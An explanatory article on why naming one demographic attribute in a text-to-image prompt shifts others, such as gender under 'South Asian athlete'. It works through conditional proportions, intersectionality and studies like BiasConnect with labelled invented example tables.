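# Why naming one demographic attribute in an image prompt changes others

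## How image models turn a description of a person into a picture

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Flux, generates pictures from a written description called a prompt. A prompt usually specifies only a few of the things that a picture of a person has to show. For example, "a photo of an athlete" leaves open the athlete's gender, age, ethnicity and clothes, and over many attempts the model produces some mixture of each. If the user then asks for "a photo of a South Asian athlete", the ethnicity changes, but the mixture of men and women can change too. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* and found that the South Asian athletes in their images were mostly men, although the prompt did not mention gender.

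"A photo of an athlete" is a neutral prompt because it names no demographic attribute. Adding the demographic modifier "South Asian" turns it into a counterfactual prompt, a copy of the original that differs in only one attribute. Any other change in the pictures must therefore come from that edit or from chance.

### From captions to pictures

A text-to-image model learns from pairs of images and captions. One large public collection, LAION-400M, holds 400 million such pairs gathered from the web. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) lists Stable Diffusion among the models trained on this collection. The captions are mostly alt text, the short descriptions that web authors attach to images. The model learns to depict an athlete or a South Asian person from the many pictures that appeared next to those words, not from a definition, and it learns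 from everything else in those pictures too.

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides the layout that current models share into three parts. A text encoder, a neural network trained earlier on web-scale data, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A second, larger network, the generative backbone, uses those numbers to produce an image. To save computing power, the backbone usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a third component then expands to full size.

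Most of these systems are built around a diffusion model. During training, developers add random noise to a picture from the collection and adjust the network until it can estimate how to remove the noise, given the caption. They repeat this at every level of noise, from light grain to pure static. To generate a new picture, the model starts from static and removes a little noise at each step, while the numbers from the text encoder steer the result through mechanisms called attention and guidance. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, with broad structure appearing before detail.

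Other image models include flow-matching models, which learn a smooth path from noise to image. Smith and colleagues treat them as the same pipeline with different mathematics. Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. These differences matter little for the athlete example, because all these designs draw a sample from a learned range of possible pictures.

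The basic procedure has no separate gender setting that the user could leave off. Even when a prompt doesn't mention gender, a realistic picture of a person has to show a face, a build and hair, and viewers will usually read a gender from them. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, based on what tended to accompany the prompt's words in training.

### One prompt, many pictures

The static at the start is random, so the same prompt gives a different picture when the static changes, often of a different-looking person. A prompt therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over images, written *p*(image | prompt), and each picture is one draw from it.

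Lai and colleagues describe the aim of training as bringing the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the data. One standard measure of the gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that the data contains. A model that minimised this divergence perfectly would produce a rare kind of picture about as often as it appears in the data. Real models depart from this ideal, but it explains why under-representation usually means a low share rather than total absence.

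A single picture is very weak evidence of bias. Suppose a model draws women and men equally often. A user who asks for four athletes will still get four men about once in sixteen tries. A model that draws men nine times out of ten will produce four men in roughly two tries out of three. Four men are therefore about ten times as likely from the second model, which is real evidence of a skew, but a balanced model still produces them too often for four pictures to be conclusive. Bias is a matter of proportions, so measuring it takes many images. Shukla and colleagues generated 48 for each prompt. With that number, a model that draws women 50% of the time will usually give a measured share between 36% and 64%. A difference of a few points between two prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while a swing from half to nearly none is unlikely to be due to chance.

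The demographic proportions in generated images depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational bias, measured the gender and ethnicity shares of generated faces for prompts in two languages. With one model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the proportion of white faces rose by about 30% when prompts for the same jobs switched from English to German.

Smith and colleagues recommend reserving "bias" for measured disparities of this sort and "fairness" for views about what the proportions ought to be. Researchers don't have to decide whether the right share of women is half, or the share in some real population of athletes, to establish that the share fell when the prompt named an ethnicity.

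### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

Three kinds of proportion come up constantly, and a café is enough to define them. Suppose it sells 100 hot drinks in a morning.

| | With milk | Without milk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Tea | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The joint distribution is the set of proportions for every combination: 60% of drinks are coffee with milk, 4% are tea with milk, and so on through the four inner cells. A marginal distribution covers one attribute taken alone, and its figures stand in the margins of the table. Here 64% of all drinks have milk and 80% are coffee. A conditional distribution gives the proportions of one attribute among the cases that share another. Among teas, 4 out of 20 have milk, or 20%. In symbols,

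P(milk | tea) = P(tea with milk) / P(tea) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20.

The marginal figures do not determine the joint ones. The café's totals would still be 80 coffees, 20 teas and 64 drinks with milk if it had put milk in all 20 teas and 44 of the coffees, but its tea drinkers would have the opposite habit.

Among all the pictures of people generated from a neutral prompt, the share that show a woman is a marginal proportion, and the share that show a South Asian woman is a joint proportion. The share of women among only the South Asian people is a conditional proportion, and the athlete example depends on this one.

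### Perceived gender and ethnicity

Filling in such a table for generated images requires deciding who counts as a woman or as South Asian. *Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit of three image generators by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, points out that the figures in these pictures have no gender or ethnicity of their own, only features that viewers interpret as social markers. Studies therefore record a perceived attribute, which is the gender, ethnicity or age that a viewer or an automatic classifier assigns to the person shown. The same caution applies to photographs of real people in training data, whose appearance may not match how they identify. When used of generated images, "women" and "South Asian athletes" are shorthand for people whom viewers or classifiers would place in those groups.

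Most studies use few categories. Shukla and colleagues asked a question-answering model multiple-choice questions about each image, with two genders and six ethnicities as options (white, black, Asian, South Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic). Girrbach and colleagues used two genders and seven ethnic groups, separating East Asian from Southeast Asian. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) uses five ethnic groups and two genders. For each image, its method multiplies the probability of each ethnic group by the probability of each gender, instead of classifying the ten combinations directly.

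One reason for coarse categories is that people disagree about finer ones. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the same 648 images and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two annotators scored 0.654 for ethnicity. The automatic classifier's agreement with them was almost as high, averaging 0.638, so most of its apparent errors may come from ambiguity in the pictures. The annotators' score is probably too high, since the researchers chose the images using labels the classifier had already assigned. Disagreement was high among the White, Latino and Middle Eastern groups and between the East and Southeast Asian groups. The annotators also confused Middle Eastern with South Asian faces, which is directly relevant to the athletes.

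Gender was easier to identify. The humans and the classifier never confused male with female, though the classifier sometimes assigned a gender to a largely hidden person based on their clothes. This matters here because inferring gender from clothes can create a link between gender and clothing in the measurements that may not exist in the images.

The other reason is the small number of images. If 48 images are spread evenly over ten combinations of attributes, each combination has fewer than five, and adding categories reduces that number further. A counterfactual prompt eases the problem because it specifies one of the two attributes. If all 48 images come from a request for South Asian athletes, and the model has complied, only gender still has to be identified from the images.

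The ten-way scheme still excludes non-binary people, as its description acknowledges, and Luccioni and colleagues object that researchers adopted binary gender and fixed ethnic groups largely for convenience. They instead generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that combined gender and ethnicity terms, sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters, and checked which clusters a model's pictures of each profession fell into. This avoids assigning an identity to anyone, but it makes simple findings such as "the share of women fell" harder to report, which is probably why the coarse labels persist. For photographs of real people, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) keeps the categories but collects several judgements per image and publishes anonymised attributes of the annotators, so that others can check whether the annotators' backgrounds affected their judgements.

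### Intersectionality

The idea that attributes can matter in combination has an older source in law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, introduced the term intersectionality to describe how American courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women. In one case she discussed, five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a seniority-based layoff. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women, all of them white, for years before 1964. The court dismissed the race claim, recommending that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company, and refused to let them combine the race and sex claims.

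As in the café table, the court looked at the totals in the margins and missed a wrong that was in one cell. Another of Crenshaw's cases shows the difficulty of looking only at the cell. A court let a Black woman named Moore use only statistics on Black women, and that sample was too small to prove anything. Studies of generated images also end up with samples that are too small whenever they divide a few dozen pictures among many groups.

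Crenshaw describes two ways disadvantages can combine. Black women often experience what she calls double discrimination, the combined effect of practices that disadvantage people by race and practices that disadvantage them by sex. Later writers call this the additive model, in which the total disadvantage can be worked out from the size of each one. But sometimes, she writes, Black women experience discrimination as Black women, "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". This is the interactive model, in which the effect of one attribute depends on the other, so separate figures for race and sex cannot predict their combined effect.

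Shukla and colleagues adopt the interactive model for image generators, and describe most earlier AI research, which compares outcomes across subgroups, as closer to the additive model. That seems slightly unfair to the earlier work, because a full count of every subgroup is a joint distribution, which can be used to calculate the conditional shares and detect an interaction. Counterfactual prompts add an intervention, in which researchers change one word and observe what else changes.

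A more serious objection applies to borrowing the concept of intersectionality at all. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of AI fairness research, finds that many papers cite intersectionality and then reduce it to comparisons between subgroups, dropping its analysis of power. Counting men and women in pictures of athletes is open to the same criticism, because the count can show a pattern but not why it exists in society or whom it harms.

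For the narrower question of why one attribute moves when a prompt names another, the interactive sense is the one needed, in a purely statistical form. If ethnicity and gender made separate contributions to the pictures, adding "South Asian" would change the ethnicity of the athletes and leave the share of women where it was:

P(woman | South Asian athlete) = P(woman | athlete).

Statisticians call this independence, and any departure from it an interaction. The departure can go in either direction. For example, the named ethnicity may come with a larger share of women in pictures of one occupation and a smaller share in pictures of another.

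## How conditional proportions make one attribute move another

When gender and ethnicity are not independent in a model's pictures, that dependence is enough to shift the proportions of one when a prompt names the other. The share of men in pictures from a neutral prompt is an average over all the ethnic groups shown. Naming one group replaces that average with the share of men within that group.

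Write *c* for the neutral prompt, *e* for perceived ethnicity and *g* for perceived gender. Then

P(g | c) = Σₑ P(e | c) · P(g | e, c).

A gender's share of the neutral prompt's pictures, P(g | c), is a sum over every ethnicity. Each term multiplies the ethnicity's share of the pictures by the gender's share within that ethnicity. If typing "South Asian" has the same effect as keeping only the South Asian people from the neutral prompt's pictures, the sum reduces to a single term, P(g | South Asian, c), and the gender mix changes whenever this differs from P(g | c).

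The following table of 1,000 athlete images is invented.

| Perceived ethnicity | Men | Women | Total | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 400 | 800 | 50% |
| South Asian | 85 | 15 | 100 | 85% |
| Black | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| All | 555 | 445 | 1,000 | 55.5% |

The neutral prompt gives 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 55.5% men. Naming "South Asian" raises the share to 85%, although no picture has changed and the model has no rule linking the word to men.

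Little of this shows in the neutral figure. The South Asian athletes are 85% men, 35 points above an even split, but they make up only a tenth of the images, so they add 3.5 points to the average. Black athletes add another 2. A sample of 48 images is too small to distinguish the resulting 55.5% from 50%, though 85% would stand out. Naming the majority group only lowers the share of men from 55.5% to 50%, because that group already dominates the average.

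### Changing the ethnic mix

Naming one ethnicity is an extreme way of changing the mix. A developer who wants more variety would more likely ask for several ethnicities in fixed proportions. If *q*(e) is the new share of each ethnicity, and the gender split within each one stays as it was, the share of gender *g* changes by

shift = Σₑ [q(e) − P(e | c)] · P(g | e, c).

Suppose the developer gives each of the three groups in the table a third of the images. The White share falls by 46.7 points and the other two rise by 23.3 points each, so the share of men changes by −0.467 × 0.50 + 0.233 × 0.85 + 0.233 × 0.70, or 12.8 points. Men now make up 68.3% of the images, so balancing ethnicity has made gender less balanced.

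The shift is zero if the mix was already *q*. It is also zero if every group has the same share of men, because the changes in the brackets always add up to zero. This is the independence condition, under which changing the ethnic mix cannot affect the gender ratio. But the shift can also be zero because the effects of different groups cancel out. If the South Asian athletes were 80% men and the Black athletes 20%, with White athletes still evenly split, men would make up half the images before and after balancing, but naming "South Asian" would still give 80% men. A correction that leaves the overall gender ratio unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the two attributes are independent.

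### When balancing helps and when it harms

Whether a shift is an improvement depends on the target distribution. Let *t* be the target share of men and *b* the starting gap, P(man | c) − *t*. After balancing, the gap is *b* plus the shift. Balancing ethnicity therefore brings gender closer to its target only if the shift has the opposite sign to *b* and is less than twice its size. A shift with the same sign widens the gap, and an opposite shift more than twice the size of *b* overshoots the target and leaves a larger gap on the other side.

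In the athlete table, with a target of half, the gap is +5.5 points and the shift is +12.8, so balancing does harm. A second invented table, for an occupation that the model mostly depicts as female, differs from the first only in the White row.

| Perceived ethnicity | Men | Women | Total | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 160 | 640 | 800 | 20% |
| South Asian | 85 | 15 | 100 | 85% |
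| Black | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |
| All | 315 | 685 | 1,000 | 31.5% |

Equal ethnic shares raise the share of men from 31.5% to 58.3%, which reduces the gap from an even split from 18.5 points to 8.3. The same two skewed groups that worsened the gender balance among athletes now offset the skew of the majority. If the White row had contained 240 men, the overall share of men would have gone from 39.5% to 61.7%, slightly farther from an even split.

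Naming "South Asian" gives 85% men in both tables. This raises the share of men by 29.5 points in the first table and by 53.5 points in the second, which is the table where balancing helps. A large shift under a named prompt therefore suggests that the attributes interact, but it doesn't show whether a correction will help. The choice of target matters just as much. If the athletes were supposed to match a sport in which 70% of players are men, the move from 55.5% to 68.3% would be a clear success.

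Shukla and colleagues turned this comparison into a score, Intersectional Sensitivity, which is the distance from the target before balancing minus the distance afterwards, so a positive score means improvement. *Bias Connect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, reported a score of −0.198 for the effect of balancing ethnicity on the gender of athletes. With two genders and a target of half, this means the gap from the target grew by about 20 percentage points, somewhat more than in the invented table. The later version gives −0.40 for this example because it rescales the distances so that 1 stands for a completely one-sided set of images.

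Balancing one attribute can also make a second more balanced and a third less so, because each attribute the prompt leaves unspecified has its own conditional proportions and its own initial imbalance. In *DebiasPI* (2025), a request for balanced race improved the gender balance but made skin tones less diverse.

### Balanced totals with empty combinations

Suppose a developer has balanced a set of 100 images on both attributes, so that half the people in the images are men and half belong to group A.

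| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Group B | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Every person in group A is a man, so anyone who names group A gets only men. The same totals would also fit other tables, such as one with 25 people in each cell.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "fairness gerrymandering" for a version of this problem, in which a system looks fair on each broad group but treats some combinations of groups very differently. The paper imagines a population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive decision only to Black men and White women. Half of all men, women, Black people and White people receive a positive decision, but no Black woman or White man does. An image generator that depicted only Black men and White women would also look balanced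 if race and gender were checked separately. Kearns and colleagues found less extreme violations of this kind after applying standard learning methods to real data, so the problem can appear without anyone designing a system to produce it.

Molina and Loiseau (2022) proved in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* that checking a classifier one attribute at a time is safe if the attributes are independent both in the population and among the people who receive each decision. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, the attributes are independent in the population but not among people who get a positive decision, because every Black person in that group is a man. Even when both requirements hold, positive rates that differ by a factor of up to 1.5 between races and up to 1.5 between genders can differ by a factor of 2.25 between combinations. Molina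 and Loiseau add that real data almost never satisfy the condition by chance. Checking every combination directly is also hard, because ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 groups, some of which will probably have no examples.

Real image generators leave many combinations of attributes nearly empty. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 1,000 portraits of "a person" with each of eight models and sorted them into 24 combinations of gender, age and race. On average, a model produced fewer than ten images for 16.5 of the 24 combinations. Some of these gaps can be found by counting a single attribute. The SANA model, for example, produced no young Black women because it produced no Black people, which a simple count by race would reveal.

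The evidence from the model FLUX is less clear. Women made up 36% of its faces, Black people 8.8%, and Black women under 40 only 1.9%. Wei and colleagues present this as an erasure that counting each attribute separately would miss. However, if gender, race and age were independent, about 2.5% of the faces would show young Black women. That is 25 images, and the researchers found 19. Chance could easily account for the difference, and most of the shortage comes from the low overall shares of women and Black people.

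Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gives much stronger evidence. If the attributes were independent, about 23 of its faces would have been young Black women, but only 6 were. Since 17.2% of its faces were women and 97.4% were young, young women must have made up at least 14.6% of all faces, yet they made up only about 4% of the Black faces. The attributes therefore interacted even with a neutral prompt that named no ethnicity.

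### Naming an ethnicity is different from selecting it

Wei and colleagues took the pictures that a neutral prompt produced and selected the Black faces among them. When a user instead adds "Black" or "South Asian" to the prompt, the text encoder's output changes, so the model draws from a different distribution, which it learned partly from pictures with that word in their captions. Selection gives P(g | e, c), while naming gives P(g | c + e), where *c* + *e* is the prompt with the ethnicity added. The two are not necessarily equal.

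A small calculation shows how they come apart. Suppose that 85% of the South Asian athletes in a training collection are men, and that a caption mentions ethnicity for 10% of the men but 20% of the women. Out of 100 such athletes, the word appears beside 8.5 men and 3 women on average. A model that reproduced its data perfectly would then respond to "a South Asian athlete" with about 74% men. In general,

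P(man | group, word) = P(man | group) · P(word | man, group) / P(word | group),

where "word" means that the caption names the group. Naming and selecting agree only if captions mention ethnicity equally often for men and women. Other features follow the same rule. If captions name an ethnicity mostly beside pictures of festivals or traditional dress, the word will bring festivals and traditional dress with it.

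The best evidence for this mechanism concerns words for gender and comes from models released in 2022. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with their training data for 62 occupations. In the training images of engineers, 25% of the people were women, but Stable Diffusion drew women only 10% of the time. Differences between captions may explain this gap, which could otherwise suggest that the model exaggerated the bias in its data. Women were 40% of the engineers in images whose captions stated a gender, and 10% in images whose captions did not. The prompt did not state a gender, and the model's output matched the training images whose captions also left it out.

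People who write captions seem to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Across the occupations, generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images. This gap fell to 4.35 points when the researchers compared the prompts only with similarly worded captions that left gender out, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves as prompts. The last figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the model nearly always produces the gender a prompt states. For captions without gender words, the gap was 2.05 points.

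In the same study, Seshadri and colleagues found that a prompt's wording could change the gender of the people pictured without naming any demographic group. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women. Ethnic terms probably carry gender associations too, though the study did not test them.

In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked five models for everyday objects, with prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people". The models changed the objects' colours and shapes according to the group named. In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 images shared the same value of some attribute, as with rose gold laptops for women. With no people to select, the models must have drawn on visual associations of the words themselves. But a phrase like "for women" describes a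 buyer, not a person in the picture, and may draw on advertising, so the effect may differ in size for athletes.

Prompts that name a person's ethnicity often seem to produce a narrower range of pictures. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a sample of Middle Eastern people generated by Stable Diffusion XL in which all the men had beards and all the women appeared to wear traditional clothes. Middle Eastern faces were the least varied of the racial groups in that study, each of which had 1,000 images. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, who tested prompts naming many stigmatised identities and found that the ethnic terms produced the least diverse skin tones. Low variety fits the idea that a word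 calls up one kind of picture but doesn't prove it, because the few Middle Eastern faces produced by the neutral prompt might have been just as uniform.

### Separating the two effects

Demographers have a tool for this kind of problem. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe how the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, in 1955, split the difference between two populations' rates into two parts. With death rates, for example, one part comes from the populations' different mixtures of ages, and the other from different death rates at the same age. Kitagawa averaged the two populations to obtain her weights. A simpler version, which uses the original gender shares and the new ethnic mix, suits image generators:

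total change = Σₑ [q(e) − P(e | c)] · P(g | e, c) + Σₑ q(e) · [P(g | c + e) − P(g | e, c)].

The first sum is the shift from changing the mix, and the second is the effect of wording. In the example of the invented athletes, suppose the word "South Asian" gives 74% men, as in the caption example, and the words for the other two groups do not change the share of men in those groups. Balancing then adds 12.8 points to the overall share of men through the mix and subtracts 3.7 through wording, so men end up at 64.6% instead of 68.3%. With different captions, the wording effect could just as well have made the skew worse.

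Shukla and colleagues estimate the result of balancing by generating images for each named ethnicity and adding up the genders, so their estimates include the wording effect. That suits corrections that add the same words to prompts, and for these the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.95 across many pairs of attributes. For ITI-GEN, which steers a model with learned tokens instead of ordinary words, the average correlation was 0.65. The gap is what one would expect if the result depends on how a correction specifies an ethnicity as well as how often. But the researchers tested the two methods on different versions of Stable Diffusion, which could also explain some of the gap.

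The averaging formula can be used to test whether selection alone explains the change, just by counting men and women in the images. If it does, the neutral prompt's share of men must lie between the lowest and highest shares among the ethnic groups it depicts. If every prompt that names one of those groups gives a higher share of men than the neutral prompt, and the differences are larger than chance allows, selection cannot be the whole explanation, and the words themselves must be changing the pictures.

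## What experiments find when a prompt names one attribute

Researchers measure how much other attributes change by generating pictures with and without the extra word and counting who appears in them. Shukla and colleagues built a tool called BiasConnect to do this and used it to test five image generators, released between 2022 and 2024, on 26 occupations. Their finding about South Asian athletes comes from this work, which remains the most direct evidence on the question.

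### How BiasConnect works

The researchers start with a neutral prompt for each occupation, such as "a photo of an athlete". They then write 26 counterfactual prompts, including two for gender and six for ethnicity, that cover eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion and setting (indoors or outdoors). Each generator produces 48 images for every prompt, including the neutral one, which makes 1,296 images per occupation and 33,696 across all 26 occupations.

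The question-answering model MiniGPT-v2 first checks whether a picture shows a person, then labels all eight attributes, so the researchers can see what happened to the seven the prompt did not name.

In the March 2025 version of the study, Shukla and colleagues next looked for pairs of attributes with a clear link. For ethnicity and gender, they made a table with a row for each of the six ethnicity prompts and columns for men and women. They then applied a chi-square test, which gives the probability of seeing differences between the rows at least this large if all six prompts were equally likely to produce a man. They kept a pair of attributes only if this probability was below 0.0001.

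A threshold this strict produces few false alarms, which matters because each occupation has 56 pairs to test, one for each way of naming one attribute and measuring another. But moderate effects also fail the test. For example, with 48 images for each gender, the shares set indoors would have to differ by about 40 percentage points, such as 70% against 30%, to pass. Even so, between 5 pairs (for nurses) and 14 (for librarians) passed in each of the seven occupations whose results the March version lists.

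The test compares the named prompts only with each other. It leaves out the neutral prompt, so it can't show whether balancing one attribute would bring another closer to its target. The researchers use Intersectional Sensitivity for that, and the later version of the study drops the chi-square test and calculates this score for every pair:

IS(x → y) = d(before) − d(after).

Here *d* is the distance between the proportions of attribute *y* and the target proportions, which are equal shares in most of the study. "Before" refers to the images from the neutral prompt, and "after" refers to equal numbers of images from each prompt that names a value of *x*.

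With two genders, the later version's distance works out as

d = |share of men − 0.5| / 0.5,

so an even split gives 0 and a set with only one gender gives 1. Suppose the neutral prompt gives 60% men and the six ethnicity prompts together give 80%. The distances are 0.2 and 0.6, and the score is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. A move from 80% men to 60% would score +0.4. A move from 80% men to 80% women would score 0, although it is a larger change than either, because the score records only the distance from the target.

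For attributes with more than two values, the researchers use the Wasserstein distance. It measures the least movement between categories needed to turn one set of proportions into another, counting both the size of the share moved and how far it moves. This suits age, because "old" is further from "young" than from "middle-aged". Ethnic groups have no such order, so scores for changes in ethnicity are harder to interpret than scores for changes in gender.

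### The result for athletes

The score of −0.40 for the gender of athletes covers the images for all six ethnicities pooled, and only a sixth of them came from the South Asian prompt. If men were the majority both before and after the prompt named an ethnicity, the score implies that they made up at most 80% of the neutral pictures and at least 70% of the pooled ones.

Most of the uncertainty in the change comes from the neutral prompt, which has 48 images, compared with 288 in the pooled set. With 48 images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the share of men rose from 60% to 80%, as in the invented example, the margin of error on the rise would be about 15 points, or 0.3 on the score's scale. A score of −0.40 is therefore fairly good evidence that balancing ethnicity raised the share of men, but weak evidence of how much. Shukla and colleagues also chose this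 example from several thousand scores, and striking effects chosen this way tend to be smaller when someone repeats the measurement.

Small samples also tend to be uneven by chance. If a model drew men and women equally often whatever the prompt, comparing 48 neutral images with 288 pooled ones would still give an average score of about +0.07, because the smaller set would usually be further from an even split. Small positive scores for this pair of attributes are therefore very weak evidence of a real difference.

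The researchers tested the effect of sample size by discarding images. Dropping 8 of the 48 changed the scores by 10.5%, and dropping 32 changed them by 31.3%. They conclude that the method tolerates moderate reductions. The test probably overstates how stable the scores are, because it compares the 48 images with subsets of the same images rather than with a new set.

### Errors in the labels

Labelling mistakes also affect the scores. When Shukla and colleagues randomly changed 5% of MiniGPT-v2's answers, the scores changed by 10%, and when they changed 10% of the answers, the scores changed by 17.3%. Arithmetic accounts for the first figure in the case of gender. If a random 5% of the gender labels are wrong, a set with 80% men appears to have 77% and a set with 60% men appears to have 59%, so a rise of 20 points looks like a rise of 18, which is 10% smaller.

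Random mistakes of this kind mostly make real shifts harder to detect, but mistakes that depend on a person's appearance could produce apparent shifts where none exist. For example, a labelling model that tended to label people with short hair as men would overcount men whenever a prompt made short hair more common. The researchers found MiniGPT-v2 nearly perfect on gender, setting and emotion, and less reliable on other attributes when the picture was ambiguous. They expect its error rate to be below the 18% that an earlier study found for the same model, but even a lower rate could greatly distort the results for attributes such as age and body type.

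People also agree much more on gender than on ethnicity, as Girrbach and colleagues' two annotators did. Experiments that name a gender and measure ethnicity rely on a harder judgement than the athlete result, which depends only on judging gender.

### Comparing the scores with real corrections

Shukla and colleagues compared their predictions with ITI-GEN, the correction that uses learned tokens, by balancing each attribute in turn for all 26 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged +0.65 but was much higher for some occupations, including musicians (+0.91) and lawyers (+0.82).

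In the March version, which compared only the pairs that passed the chi-square test, Shukla and colleagues found an average of +0.696. Individual occupations ranged from +0.399 for pharmacists to +0.997 for nurses. The nurses' figure comes from only five pairs, so it is weak evidence of near-perfect prediction.

All these correlations should be discounted somewhat, because the predicted and actual scores both subtract a distance from the same starting value, the neutral prompt's distance from the target. An attribute that starts out badly skewed can improve under almost any change, while one that starts out balanced can only get worse. The two scores therefore tend to rise and fall together even if the method predicts the corrected images badly. If the starting, predicted and actual distances were unrelated and varied by the same amount, the correlation between the scores would still be 0.5.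 A result of 0.65 is higher than that, but it is modest support for the predictions. A stronger test would compare the predicted and actual distances directly.

### Other attributes that move

The same experiment also found links beyond gender and ethnicity. When Shukla and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 for librarians, those in informal clothes tended to look happy and those in formal clothes tended to look serious. Balancing clothing therefore made the emotions more varied, with a score of +0.31. For musicians in Flux's images, balancing gender made the ages less varied.

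In the March version, Shukla and colleagues found that, in images of salespeople, naming different ethnicities varied the clothes more than naming different kinds of clothes did. One possible reason is that the generator associated the ethnic terms with particular styles of dress and only partly followed "in formal attire" and "in informal attire".

These links differ between generators. When the researchers combined the results for all occupations, age changed least in Kandinsky 2.2 when prompts named other attributes. In Playground 2.5, naming a body type had the least effect on the other attributes. If the links simply reflected facts about society, the generators would probably resemble each other more closely.

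The researchers also compared one set of links with photographs from the web, using 48 images of computer programmers, 48 of male programmers and 48 of female programmers. Balancing gender made body types more varied in the photographs but less varied in Stable Diffusion's images. With so few pictures, this result is only suggestive, and the photographs did not come from Stable Diffusion's training data.

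In the later version, Shukla and colleagues used web photographs as the target instead of equal shares. Most programmers in those photographs wore informal clothes. For Kandinsky, balancing clothing had an effect on clothing itself of +0.88 when the target was equal shares and −0.79 when it was the photographs. The generated images were the same in both cases, so the reversal came entirely from the choice of target.

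### Naming a place

Researchers had tried simpler versions of this experiment on earlier models. For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023), Ghosh and Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 50 images for each of 136 prompts. Some prompts described "a person from" one of six continental regions or 27 countries, and others replaced "person" with "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender". They chose "a person from Asia" over "an Asian person" to avoid mixing up place and ethnicity.

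The researchers compared images using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, rather than counting men and women. CLIP gives each pair of images a similarity score from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (nearly identical). If the pictures of "a person from Europe" resembled those of "a man from Europe" more than those of "a woman from Europe", the researchers took this as a sign that the image generator treated a man as the default. The table gives some of their average scores.

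| Place named in the prompt | Similarity of "person" to "man" | Similarity of "person" to "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Europe | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| North America | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Asia | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Africa | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Latin America | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| India | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Bangladesh | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mexico | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Egypt | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Naming a place changed the lean towards men, but in different directions. The lean was strongest for Europe and North America and weaker than in the neutral prompt for Latin America. Images for Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt leaned towards women. The gender balance for India was close to that of the neutral prompt, which suggests that "South Asian" doesn't always increase the share of men and that the word "athlete" also has an effect.

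This evidence is indirect, because two pictures can score as similar just by sharing a background or a style of dress. The Egyptian figures therefore don't prove that most people in the "person from Egypt" images were women. Each average covers 2,500 comparisons but only 100 images, so differences as small as those for Bangladesh and Mexico could easily be chance. Ghosh and Caliskan also rated pairs of images by eye, and their ratings agreed well with the scores. This confirms that the scores measure overall resemblance, but they still don't show how many people of each gender were pictured.

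### When the model ignores the extra word

These experiments rely on the named attribute appearing in the images. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) tested whether it does with DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. They added gender, race and age words to occupational prompts, generated 250 images for each prompt, and labelled them automatically.

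Both models sometimes ignored the added word, usually when it went against the stereotype for the job. In Stable Diffusion's images of "a female police officer", 24% of the people were men. Women made up 53% of the images for "a male receptionist" and 60% for "a male administrative assistant". At least 9% of DALL-E 2's images for "black mail carrier" and "black crane operator" showed white people.

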